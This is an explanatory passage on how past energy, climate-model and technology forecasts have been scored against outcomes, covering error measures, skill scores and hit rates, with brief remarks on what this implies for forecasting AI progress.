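# Long-range technology and environmental forecasts checked against outcomes, and what their errors imply for AI

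## What a scenario forecast is and how it differs from a prediction

A scenario forecast describes how some quantity, such as world energy demand or carbon dioxide emissions, would change over the coming decades if certain assumptions held. Companies, governments, international agencies and research groups have produced such forecasts since the 1960s. The lead time, which is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it covers, is often ten to fifty years. Officials and firms use the forecasts to plan investments, and climate scientists use them as inputs to their models. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the old forecasts with the statistics.

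Comparing scenarios with outcomes is complicated because most scenario writers deny that they are forecasting. Whether this excuses them when their numbers turn out wrong depends on what kind of claim they are making in a scenario.

### Prediction, projection and scenario

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, while a projection is a claim that something could happen under some conditions. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, takes this distinction from the climate scientist Michael MacCracken. A prediction can include a probability, as in "there is a 70% chance that oil demand will be higher in 2040 than today."

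Climate researchers make a similar distinction. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* repeats definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A climate prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, whereas a climate projection is a simulation of how it would respond to an assumed path of emissions.

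The scenario is the "if" in such a statement. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines it as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Paltsev sets out MacCracken's distinction, but then says he will treat "outlook" and "forecast" as synonyms of "scenario".

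A little notation shows what is at stake. Let *Y* be an outcome, say oil demand above some level in 2040, and let *A*₁, *A*₂, … *A*ₙ be scenarios that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Then

P(*Y*) = P(*Y* | *A*₁) P(*A*₁) + P(*Y* | *A*₂) P(*A*₂) + … + P(*Y* | *A*ₙ) P(*A*ₙ).

A forecaster who makes a prediction gives the probability of an outcome, P(*Y*). A publisher of scenarios typically gives something like the probability of that outcome under each set of assumptions, P(*Y* | *A*ᵢ), but not the probability of the assumptions themselves, P(*A*ᵢ). Someone deciding whether to build a refinery needs P(*Y*), and so has to assign probabilities to the assumptions, knowingly or not.

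### Baseline, exploratory and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions with predictive, explorative and normative modes of thinking. In energy and climate work, readers who want to know what will happen usually consult a baseline scenario, which describes what follows if present policies or trends continue.

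The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes a baseline of this sort called the Current Policies Scenario. For example, Japan's rules for new cars target fuel use of about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that, for this scenario, the IEA's modellers assume Japan meets the standard but never tightens it, so new cars still use about 4 litres in 2050. In the companion Stated Policies Scenario, they assume Japan keeps tightening the standard, and the figure falls to about 3 litres.

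An exploratory scenario describes something that could happen, without claiming that it is likely. In January 1973 the oil company Shell circulated six such scenarios among its managers. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes one of them, the "Dirigiste Solution", in which the governments of oil-consuming countries intervene in energy markets with subsidies and limits on consumption.

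A normative scenario starts from a goal and works backwards. The IEA's Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, for example, is a path for the energy sector consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. The agency has updated it every year since 2021. The goal has stayed the same, but because the world has been slow to cut emissions, each update has a steeper path and higher peak warming. In the 2024 version, temperatures peak just below 1.6 °C around 2040 and fall back below 1.5 °C by 2100.

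The IEA itself classes its Current Policies Scenario as "exploratory". A scenario based on present policies also doesn't necessarily continue present trends. The IEA warns that new technologies tend to spread more slowly in this scenario than they have in recent years, because its modellers assume that obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance hold them back. The policies that count as present also vary. The IPCC (2014) allowed for measures already in force, legislated or planned, but some of the modelling groups whose baselines it collected left out even existing policies, according to *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020). Anyone scoring an old baseline therefore first has to find out what its modellers held fixed.

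### From Herman Kahn to the IPCC

Histories of scenario forecasting usually begin with Herman Kahn, an American strategist. In 1947 he joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, where he studied a kind of war that nobody had yet fought and so had little experience to draw on. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. He then wrote *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years* with Anthony Wiener. The word "speculation" was accurate, since Kahn and Wiener, according to Börjeson and colleagues, would have refused to apply the term "scenario" to predictive work at all. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar practice in France at the same time. Wilkinson and Kupers describe the American school as drawn to probabilities, while the French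 school was drawn to what should happen.

Shell turned to scenarios because its forecasts did not look far enough ahead. The computerised planning system it introduced in 1965 covered six years, which was too short for new oil projects, so its planners tried studies of the year 2000 and then asked a dozen of the larger operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. Pierre Wack, who later directed the work, was at the French subsidiary and knew Kahn's method. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, his team took two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's oil regime, and gave each two possible values, which produced four scenarios. These were nearly useless because each implied a simple strategy and the strategies contradicted one another.

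Wack concluded from the failure that a planner should first separate what is already settled from what is open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, one can say with little doubt that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later. Wack was happy to make predictions of this kind, but he thought there were seldom enough settled elements to support a single overall forecast.

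Shell began a trial of scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, a few months before the oil embargo that made the method famous. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland dropped the American school's probabilities and the French school's ideals, and required only that a scenario be plausible. Their version spread widely. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report that traced 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed to Shell's process. Even so, *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's verdict of "methodological chaos".

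The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* gives tables of quantities for named years, so a reader can check them against the statistics, which is hardly possible with a narrative scenario such as "Dirigiste Solution". Paltsev's series of editions begins in 1994, with projections to 2010, and the IEA dates the annual report from 1998. The lead times in the editions he examined range from 14 to 28 years.

*The costs of shifting scenarios* (Fakhruddin and Sillmann) sketches the history of the IPCC's scenarios, from the SA90 set used in its first assessment to the Shared Socio-economic Pathways of the sixth. For the fifth assessment, in 2013 and 2014, climate scientists worked mainly with four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each is numbered by its approximate radiative forcing in 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre), which is the change in the balance of energy entering and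 leaving the atmosphere. RCP8.5 is the highest, with warming of more than 4 °C by the end of the century. Separately, the IPCC invited modelling groups to submit emissions scenarios, accepted 1,184 of them, and sorted them into baselines and mitigation scenarios. The Shared Socio-economic Pathways add five storylines about population, income and technology, which researchers can combine with different levels of forcing.

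### Can a scenario be wrong?

The IEA writes of its *World Energy Outlook* that "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast." The IPCC includes a similar disclaimer in its definition of a scenario, and in 2014 it described baselines as "counterfactual constructions" that show how high emissions would go without further policy.

The statement "if governments add no climate policy, emissions will reach 50 billion tonnes" is not refuted if governments add some and emissions reach only 40 billion, because its condition was not met. The Shell tradition goes further. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at the company, say that the state of the world at a scenario's end date matters less than the clarity of the story and its power to open managers' minds, so by that standard a scenario could succeed even if nothing it described happened.

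Readers can turn a set of scenarios into a forecast by deciding for themselves which one is most likely. This happened even at Shell, the company that insisted hardest that scenarios are not forecasts. By the mid-1970s its planners commonly offered managers three scenarios at a time, and the managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the planners normally offered two. Paltsev observes that policy makers, too, often want one number. Some publishers single out a scenario for them. The IEA used to present one scenario as central and described it as "the clearest picture possible" of where existing and planned policies would lead.

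Burgess and colleagues point out that climate researchers often set a high pathway beside a low one, which gives the impression that the high one is business as usual and that the gap between them measures the benefit of cutting emissions. The IPCC's 2019 report on oceans and ice focused on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, and the 2018 US National Climate Assessment focused on RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Both reports avoided the phrase "business as usual" but still used RCP8.5 as their reference. Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

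A baseline can be badly wrong even if it is called a counterfactual. An analyst estimates the benefit of a policy by subtracting the damage expected with the policy from the damage expected without it. If that baseline is too high, the analyst overestimates both the benefit and the effort needed to reach a given target. This error is harder to catch than an error in a prediction, because the world without the policy never occurs.

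Readers can still check the parts of a scenario that don't depend on its condition. Burgess and colleagues found that energy-related emissions grew more slowly between 2005 and 2017 than in 83% of the baselines in the IPCC's fifth assessment, mainly because income per head grew more slowly than the modellers had projected. They point to events such as the 2008–2009 recession and the Syrian civil war. Neither was a climate policy, so the baselines' condition does little to excuse the error. The IEA's assumptions about population and economic growth can be checked too, because they are the same in every scenario within an edition and so are effectively forecasts.

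The "not a forecast" defence works well for normative scenarios. If the world misses the IEA's net-zero path, that is a result of what governments and companies did and is hardly evidence of poor foresight by the IEA. The defence also works for an exploratory scenario as long as nobody treats the scenario as the expected course, but it is weak for baselines.

Burgess and colleagues, who credit Pielke and Ritchie (2020), distinguish scenarios by how they are used. In exploratory use, researchers ask what would follow from some path, which may be deliberately extreme. In policy-relevant use, people plan by the scenario, so realism matters more. The two "should be evaluated differently", they write. In a University of Colorado release (CU Boulder, 2020), Burgess says that policy built on anticipated futures calls for "the most realistic scenarios possible". "Exploratory" in this sense describes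 how a reader uses a scenario, so any of the three kinds above can have either use. For example, whatever the IEA calls its Current Policies Scenario, a ministry that budgets by it is using it for policy.

RCP8.5 shows why it matters how a scenario is used. Eos' *The debate over the United Nations energy emissions projections* reports a study in which RCP8.5 slightly underestimated total emissions when land use was counted along with fossil fuels. A scientist studying physical risk may care mainly about that total. Burgess and colleagues object that the case for the pathway up to 2050 depends on future land-use emissions well above those in any of the newer IPCC scenarios. According to Eos, even defenders of RCP8.5 accept that it should not be called "business as usual", because the world already has climate policies.

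### Four ways to miss

A baseline can be wrong, and four types of error come up repeatedly.

An extrapolation error occurs when a forecaster assumes a past growth rate will continue and it changes, or expects a trend to change and it continues, as with the IEA's low projections of solar power. An omitted driver is a cause that affected the outcome but that the modellers left out or held fixed. For example, the IPCC baselines that Burgess and colleagues examined leave out the economic damage from climate change. A missed discontinuity is a sudden change in a quantity's level or growth rate that is large relative to its earlier variation and that the forecaster did not allow for. Forecast ranges are too narrow when outcomes fall outside them more often than the forecaster's stated confidence implies.

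The same IPCC baselines gave a narrow range for population growth between 2005 and 2017 that proved quite accurate, so a narrow range is not a flaw in itself.

### What people forecast about AI

Forecasters of artificial intelligence work with four main quantities. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The second is the score the best systems reach on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The third is the length of task a system can manage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses this as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The fourth is the date of a milestone, such as the year in which AI systems can do most paid work as well as people.

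Extending the curve of training compute at its past growth rate produces something close to a baseline, while giving a 50% chance of a milestone by 2035 is an unconditional prediction.

Long-range forecasts of this kind mostly lack a track record, because a twenty-year forecast made in 2020 cannot be checked until 2040. In energy and emissions, unlike in AI so far, the same institutions have projected the same quantities in edition after edition, and their projections can be checked against official statistics. This makes it possible to study whether errors lean in one direction and how fast they grow with lead time. Paltsev interprets the energy record as showing that scenario writers overestimate how much the future will look like the recent past, and people who forecast AI may do the same.

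The energy system changes more slowly than AI because power stations and pipelines last for decades, and this difference affects the size of forecast errors. Paltsev found that the IEA's 1994 projection of world energy demand in 2010 was only about 10% off after sixteen years, whereas a quantity that doubles every year grows by 10% in about seven weeks.

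## How an old forecast is scored

An audit of an old forecast has five steps. The auditor establishes what the forecaster claimed, finds the outcome in the same units, chooses a measure of error, compares the forecast with one from a simple rule, and asks why the forecast missed. The first four steps are mostly routine, though it is easy to make mistakes in them. The last is harder because a forecaster can understand a system well and still miss because of bad inputs, or misunderstand it and be right by luck.

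### Fixing the claim and finding the outcome

In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published three projections of global warming. Scenario A was a high extreme, Scenario C was a low one, and the team described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scoring Scenario A as Hansen's forecast means judging him on a path he expected to be too high.

The auditor also has to decide which forecasts to score, preferably before seeing how they did, because people tend to remember the spectacular failures and successes. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for papers that gave both a path of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. They found eleven, published between 1970 and 1993, containing fourteen projections. They then added the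 main projections from the first three IPCC assessments, for a total of seventeen.

The choice of which forecasts to score can change the result. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) looked back at forecasts of American energy use in 2000, including dozens from a US Department of Energy review. Almost all were too high. The physicist Amory Lovins had drawn a path for energy use that came very close to the actual level, but the review left it out, so an auditor who relied on the review alone would have missed the most accurate figure of the period.

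The actual outcome is often hard to establish. Climate modellers report air temperature over the whole globe, but the observed records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface. Trends in the combined measure run about 7% lower. Hausfather and colleagues could not correct for this because the old papers gave no sea-surface figures, so their comparison makes the models look slightly too warm. For US energy use in 2000, Craig and colleagues give 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) in their text and 105 in a figure. This 2% discrepancy matters little for a forecast that was off by a third, but would matter a good deal for one that was off by 3%.

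### Measuring the error

Let *F* be the forecast, *A* the outcome, *Y*₀ the value when the forecaster made the forecast, and *T* the lead time in years. The basic measure is

log error = ln(*F*/*A*).

The log error is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome. It is zero for an exact forecast, positive for one that was too high and negative for one that was too low. Using logarithms makes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equal in size. A forecast of twice the outcome has a log error of +0.69 and a forecast of half the outcome has −0.69, whereas the percentage errors would be +100% and −50%. For small misses the two measures nearly agree, so a log error of 0.05 means the forecast was about 5% too high.

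Log errors usually grow with lead time, which makes it unfair to compare a ten-year forecast with a thirty-year one. The growth error deals with this by comparing yearly rates:

growth error = ln(*F*/*Y*₀)/*T* − ln(*A*/*Y*₀)/*T* = (log error)/*T*.

A log error of 0.3 equals a growth error of 3 percentage points a year over ten years, but only 1 point a year over thirty. This conversion assumes that the forecaster had the starting value right. If she didn't, part of the log error comes from that initial mistake.

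In an invented example, a ministry forecasts in 2000 that its country will use 180 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020. The country actually used 64 in 1980, 100 in 2000 and 140 in 2020. The ministry's log error is ln(180/140), or 0.25, and its growth error is about 1.3 percentage points a year.

One way to judge the forecast is to compare it with forecasts made from past figures alone. The no-change forecast is *Y*₀, which is 100 in the example. The trend forecast is *Y*₀(1 + *g*)ᵀ, where *g* is the past yearly growth rate. In the example *g* is about 2.3%, which gives 156.

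| | Forecast for 2020 (TWh) | Log error | Growth error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 180 | +0.25 | +1.3 |
| No-change forecast | 100 | −0.34 | −1.7 |
| Trend forecast | 156 | +0.11 | +0.5 |

A skill score turns the comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − *E*(forecast)/*E*(rule),

where *E* is the typical size of the errors. For a set of forecasts this is usually the root mean square (square the log errors, average them, take the square root), and for a single forecast it is just the log error without its sign. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A forecast no better than the rule has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The ministry scores 0.25 against the no-change forecast and −1.3 against the trend forecast. So its experts did better than someone who expected nothing to happen, and a good deal worse than someone with a ruler.

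For anything that usually grows, the no-change forecast is easy to beat. The trend forecast is harder to beat, but it depends on how far back the auditor measures the trend, so the auditor should choose that starting point in advance too. Elaborate methods do not reliably beat the trend forecast. Craig and colleagues cite an analysis of American utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 in which statistical models of the economy did no better in any sector than extrapolation and judgment.

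If the forecaster gave a range, the auditor can also compute coverage:

coverage = (number of outcomes inside their ranges)/(number of ranges).

Suppose the ministry published five forecasts, each with a range that it said had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and three outcomes fell inside. Coverage is 60%, which looks overconfident. But a forecaster whose 80% ranges are exactly right will get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, assuming the five outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, since one recession can push demand for electricity, oil and gas out of their ranges together. Coverage becomes informative only with many forecasts from different periods. (Given such a record, forecasters can also build new ranges from the size of their past errors.)

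### Wrong inputs or a wrong response

Most long-range forecasts have two parts. The forecaster assumes a path for inputs such as income, prices or emissions, then uses a model to work out how the quantity of interest responds. Either part can be wrong. Conditional scoring separates the two sources of error by estimating what the same model would have predicted with the inputs that actually occurred.

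Write *M*(*x*) for the model's result with inputs *x*. If the forecaster assumed inputs *x*′ and the world supplied *x*, then *F* = *M*(*x*′) and

ln(*F*/*A*) = ln(*M*(*x*′)/*M*(*x*)) + ln(*M*(*x*)/*A*).

The first term is the input error and the second is the response error. Suppose the ministry expected the economy to grow by 80% over the twenty years and electricity use to grow at the same rate, but the economy grew by 50%. With the true figure, its model would have given 150 terawatt-hours. The input error is ln(180/150), or 0.18, and the response error is ln(150/140), or 0.07. Nearly three quarters of the total error came from the economic forecast, so the ministry should examine that forecast before rebuilding its model of electricity use. Analysts can split an error in projected emissions into more terms, for population, income, energy use and the carbon content of energy.

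A forecast can also miss when its price assumptions turn out to be about right. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast American energy use in 2000, assuming oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Craig and colleagues report that these were about the average prices in 2000. The forecast was 168 exajoules, more than 60% too high. The assumed prices for 2000 can't explain the error, though prices may not have followed the expected path in the years before. Later researchers found that models of this type give the correct total for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the way the models handled technological change. An auditor who checked only the total could therefore have scored a run with those unrealistic prices as accurate.

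Some models' results follow almost directly from their input assumptions, so scoring their forecasts mostly means scoring those assumptions. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, took key input assumptions from the institute's multimillion-dollar energy study and reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator.

### Seventeen climate projections

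Climate models are the best-known case of conditional scoring. The input is radiative forcing, which depends on how much people emit, and the response is the resulting warming. Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict economic growth or technology, and that a fair test of the physics must allow for errors in the assumed forcing.

They first compared each projection's warming trend directly with the trends in five observational records, from the year of publication to 2017 or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the seventeen projections were consistent, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

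Rerunning models from the 1970s was not an option, so for the second comparison they used a ratio:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*.

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human causes, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the result is the warming, in degrees, that goes with a doubling. Hausfather and colleagues computed this value for each projection and for the observations. If a modeller assumed too much forcing but had the physics right, Δ*T* and Δ*F* are both too large, but their ratio is still correct.

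On this measure, fourteen of the seventeen projections agreed with observations, a net gain of four. Five that had failed now passed, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, and one that had passed now failed.

Scenario B shows how the adjustment works. It projected 54% more warming than occurred after 1988, mainly because Hansen's team assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Forcing in the scenario rose 27% faster than the best estimate of the actual rise. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the error on a log scale came from the inputs.

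The method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, which holds when forcing rises at a moderate pace. In Scenario C, forcing is flat after 2000, but temperatures keep rising for a while because the oceans respond slowly, so the ratio comes out too high. Scenario C failed both comparisons. A poor projection can also easily pass when the record is short and noisy, because the confidence interval is wide. For the IPCC's 2001 projection, for example, the interval for the adjusted skill score ran from −0.13 to 0.98. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of data was too little to conclude much from.

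The skill scores are more informative. Hausfather and colleagues compared each projection with a no-change forecast, using errors in the temperature trend instead of log errors. The average score was 0.69, so the typical projection removed about two thirds of the error of assuming no warming. In 1970, no change was a plausible forecast because the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. By 2001, a forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat, but they did not compare the projections with one.

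The average skill after the adjustment was also 0.69, because some scores rose and others fell. Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79 and the IPCC's first projection from 0.63 to 0.86, but the scores of several projections from the 1970s fell. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which passed the plain comparison but failed the adjusted one, dropped from 0.91 to 0.41.

The older modellers made two mistakes that offset each other, so their projected temperatures came out about right. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing immediately, ignoring the heat that the oceans take up, and so projected too much warming for a given amount of forcing. They also counted only carbon dioxide, and so underestimated the total forcing.

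RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models are getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". This seems fair for the seventeen as a group, although the qualifier "mostly" is needed. A model's good record does not automatically carry over to its successors. RealClimate later warned that a newer generation of models disagree too widely about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, and suggested excluding the extreme ones from official projections.

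### Right totals from wrong parts

Energy forecasts have also looked accurate by luck. In 1963 Resources for the Future, an American research institute, published *Resources in America's Future*, which projected supply and demand for all the country's major resources from 1960 to 2000. It assumed steady growth in energy use. In the 1960s, actual use grew faster than projected. After the 1973 oil embargo it grew much more slowly, and in 1980 the two errors happened to cancel, so the twenty-year forecast would have looked almost perfect if scored that year.

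After 1980, the study no longer had an error on the low side to offset the one on the high side. Its medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, against an outcome of 103, which is a log error of 0.31. That averages to a growth error of about 0.8 percentage points a year over the forty years from 1960. But since the forecast was about right in 1980, the error built up in the second twenty years, at about 1.6 points a year. The study's lead author, Hans Landsberg, revisited it two decades later and wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating, typically without realizing it."

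An auditor can guard against this by scoring a forecast at several dates. The study's forecasts were too low for 1970, right for 1980 and too high for 2000. A forecaster who had foreseen the break in the 1970s would not have produced that pattern.

Errors can also cancel within a single year. In 1976 Lovins described a "soft energy path" for the United States, in which the country would use energy much more efficiently and move from fossil and nuclear fuels to renewable ones. His forecast of total energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, while nearly everyone else's at the time was far too high, but he got the mix of fuels wrong. According to Craig and colleagues, he had renewables supplying 26% of energy in 2000 and nuclear power supplying none. The actual shares were 7% and 22%.

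As printed, the four shares for Lovins's path add up to 75% and the four actual shares to 114%, so they can't all be shares of a single total. The direction of the difference is still clear, because the country kept its nuclear plants and built far less renewable supply than he wanted.

Lovins's curve also had the wrong slope: it is falling when it reaches 2000, whereas actual energy use rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s, from 87 to 103 exajoules. The two lines crossed at about 2000, the round-number year that forecasters of the 1970s preferred. If they had preferred 2010, his path might have a weaker reputation today.

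Lovins was not merely lucky, because he was right on his main point, that the American economy could grow on far less energy than the official forecasts allowed. He deserves credit for that, but not for the fuel mix. He wanted to show that a low-energy future was feasible, so his path is closer to a normative scenario than to a prediction. In a survey of close to 200 experts at the time, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his work an E for analytical quality, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A−. Neither grade was much of a guide to which parts of the path would hold up.

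### When a model can be validated

The climate projections did much better than the energy forecasts, although both reached decades ahead. Hodges and Dewar, two researchers at RAND, proposed a distinction that helps to explain why. They call a model "validatable" if it has the potential to yield predictions that deserve high confidence. As Craig and colleagues report them, the conditions concern the situation that the model describes:

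1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure also stays constant when conditions that the model doesn't specify vary.
4. People can collect ample and accurate data about it.

A satellite's orbit meets all four conditions, which is why satellite navigation works. Meeting them doesn't guarantee unlimited precision, because even a well-understood physical system can be chaotic.

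Craig and colleagues argue that long-range energy models fail the second and third conditions. For decades American energy use rose in step with economic output, and forecasters built that relation into their models. It broke down after 1973, when people started paying attention to efficiency, so the models failed the second condition. They fail the third because events outside the model, such as an embargo or a new law on refrigerator efficiency, change how people inside it behave. A modeller could add the embargo afterwards, but the model will always leave out something else.

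Koomey (2016), in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today*, distinguishes physical systems, which can have a constant structure, from economic systems, which almost never do. The climate projections fit this distinction. The response of temperature to forcing is physical and was much the same in 2017 as in 1970, but emissions depend on people, and the modellers predicted them badly. Most of the old projections overestimated the carbon dioxide in the air, and in some the concentration rose twice as fast as it really did.

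*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that no model of a natural system, even a physical one, can be validated, because natural systems are open to outside influences and more than one model can produce the same result. A model can correctly predict an observation and still be false, so a match confirms it only partially. Mitchell's projection, for example, agreed with measured temperatures even though it left out the oceans.

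Hodges and Dewar disagree with Oreskes and colleagues less than it seems, because they address different questions. Hodges and Dewar ask whether we can justifiably have confidence in a model's predictions, while Oreskes and colleagues ask whether agreement with observations can prove the model true. An engineer can trust an orbit calculation without answering the second question.

A hindcast tests an energy model by running it on data up to some earlier date and comparing the result with what followed, but modellers have usually already seen what followed. Sanstad explains in *Assessing Agent-Based Models for Regulatory Applications* that long-range energy modellers commonly adjust the rate of improvement in energy productivity until the model roughly reproduces the historical trend. Agreement with that trend is then not evidence that the model can forecast. Climate modellers also tune their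 models, which is one reason Hausfather and colleagues scored only the years after each model's publication.

Another common check is to change a parameter slightly and see whether the result changes much. Sanstad points out that this gives information only about the model. If the result barely changes but the model is wrong, the model is "robustly inaccurate".

### What an audit can still establish

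Even if nobody can validate long-range energy models, one reason to score their forecasts is that scoring can rule out faulty models. When a forecast misses badly despite correct inputs, something in the model's account of how the system responds is wrong. An accurate forecast is less informative, because the forecaster may have understood the system or made errors that cancelled out.

Scoring many forecasts together can also reveal errors that the forecasters share. A single forecast of energy use in 2000 that was too high might be bad luck. When nearly all of several dozen are too high, the forecasters probably shared an assumption. But they were also reading one another and looking at the same history, so their errors are not independent pieces of evidence.

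Checking old forecasts sometimes shows that a forecaster was wrongly blamed. California had repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001, and many people blamed the state's Energy Commission for failing to foresee the growth in demand. The commission checked its forecasts back to 1988 and found that it had generally overestimated peak demand, with errors mostly 5% or less. Craig and colleagues attributed the crisis to a combination of other causes, including a dry winter that reduced hydroelectric supply, many power plants shutting down at once, and market rules that suppliers could exploit.

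Accuracy is only one way to judge a model. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that a model built for short-term prediction needs different tests from one built for long-term policy analysis. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, lists six legitimate uses for models that nobody can adequately validate, with combat models as his main example. Craig and colleagues count training, bookkeeping and persuasion among the uses of energy models. These points are reasonable, but an inaccurate forecast still does harm when a utility relies on it and builds power stations for demand that never comes.

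Forecasts are hard to score when they change the outcome. A warning can turn out wrong because people acted on it, and a forecast can help make itself true. In the late 1970s, nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley had an air conditioner, so the same Energy Commission reasoned that they would not buy many more and that growth in electricity use would slow. Growth did slow, but the state had meanwhile written the commission's technical analysis into law, and the new rules lowered demand and led utilities to cancel orders for power plants. An auditor can establish that the forecast was right and that the state acted on it, but not how much electricity California would have used if the state had ignored it.

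## Hit rates in audits of technology forecasts

Many technology forecasts claim that some device or practice will exist by a certain year. They give no quantity to compare with an outcome, so auditors can't compute a log error and instead mark each claim right or wrong. The hit rate is the share marked right. Published hit rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 89%, and much of this spread comes from differences in how auditors marked the claims.

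### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts each rate every item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (what were they thinking?), with 3 meaning "not yet". About 45 of the 100 items had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

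Averaging the judges' ratings makes this test stricter than it looks. If five of the eight judges rate an item 2 and the other three rate it 3, the average is about 2.4 and the item fails, although most of the panel thought it had come true.

The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts about the business use of computers and home reception of satellite broadcasts, and some of their worst to forecasts about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

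Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than 45%, so they were badly overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean several things, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the items on the main list more than 83%.

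### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts, mostly for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. They discarded statements too vague to assess, which left 81 forecasts, such as one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

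Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, each scoring only those in fields they knew. They counted a statement as true if by 2020 someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into operation, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The paper came out in 2018, so they were judging the forecasts two years early.

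The 81 statements scored 0.76 on average. If half credit or more counts as right, 66 of them (81%) were right. If only more than half credit counts, 59 (73%) were. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a field where research has advanced and continues. This is a weak test, because a forecast of a weapon that nobody has managed to build can meet it. Armies that read such forecasts and fund the research also help them meet it.

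As in Albright's audit, forecasts about information technology did better. Statements about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest average, 0.50, partly because the sources contradicted one another. According to one statement, an aerial gunship would have a working electromagnetic gun, and according to another, no ground or air platform would. Two statements about laser weapons conflict in the same way. At most two of these four statements could have come true, and the category has only nine.

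### Getting the year right

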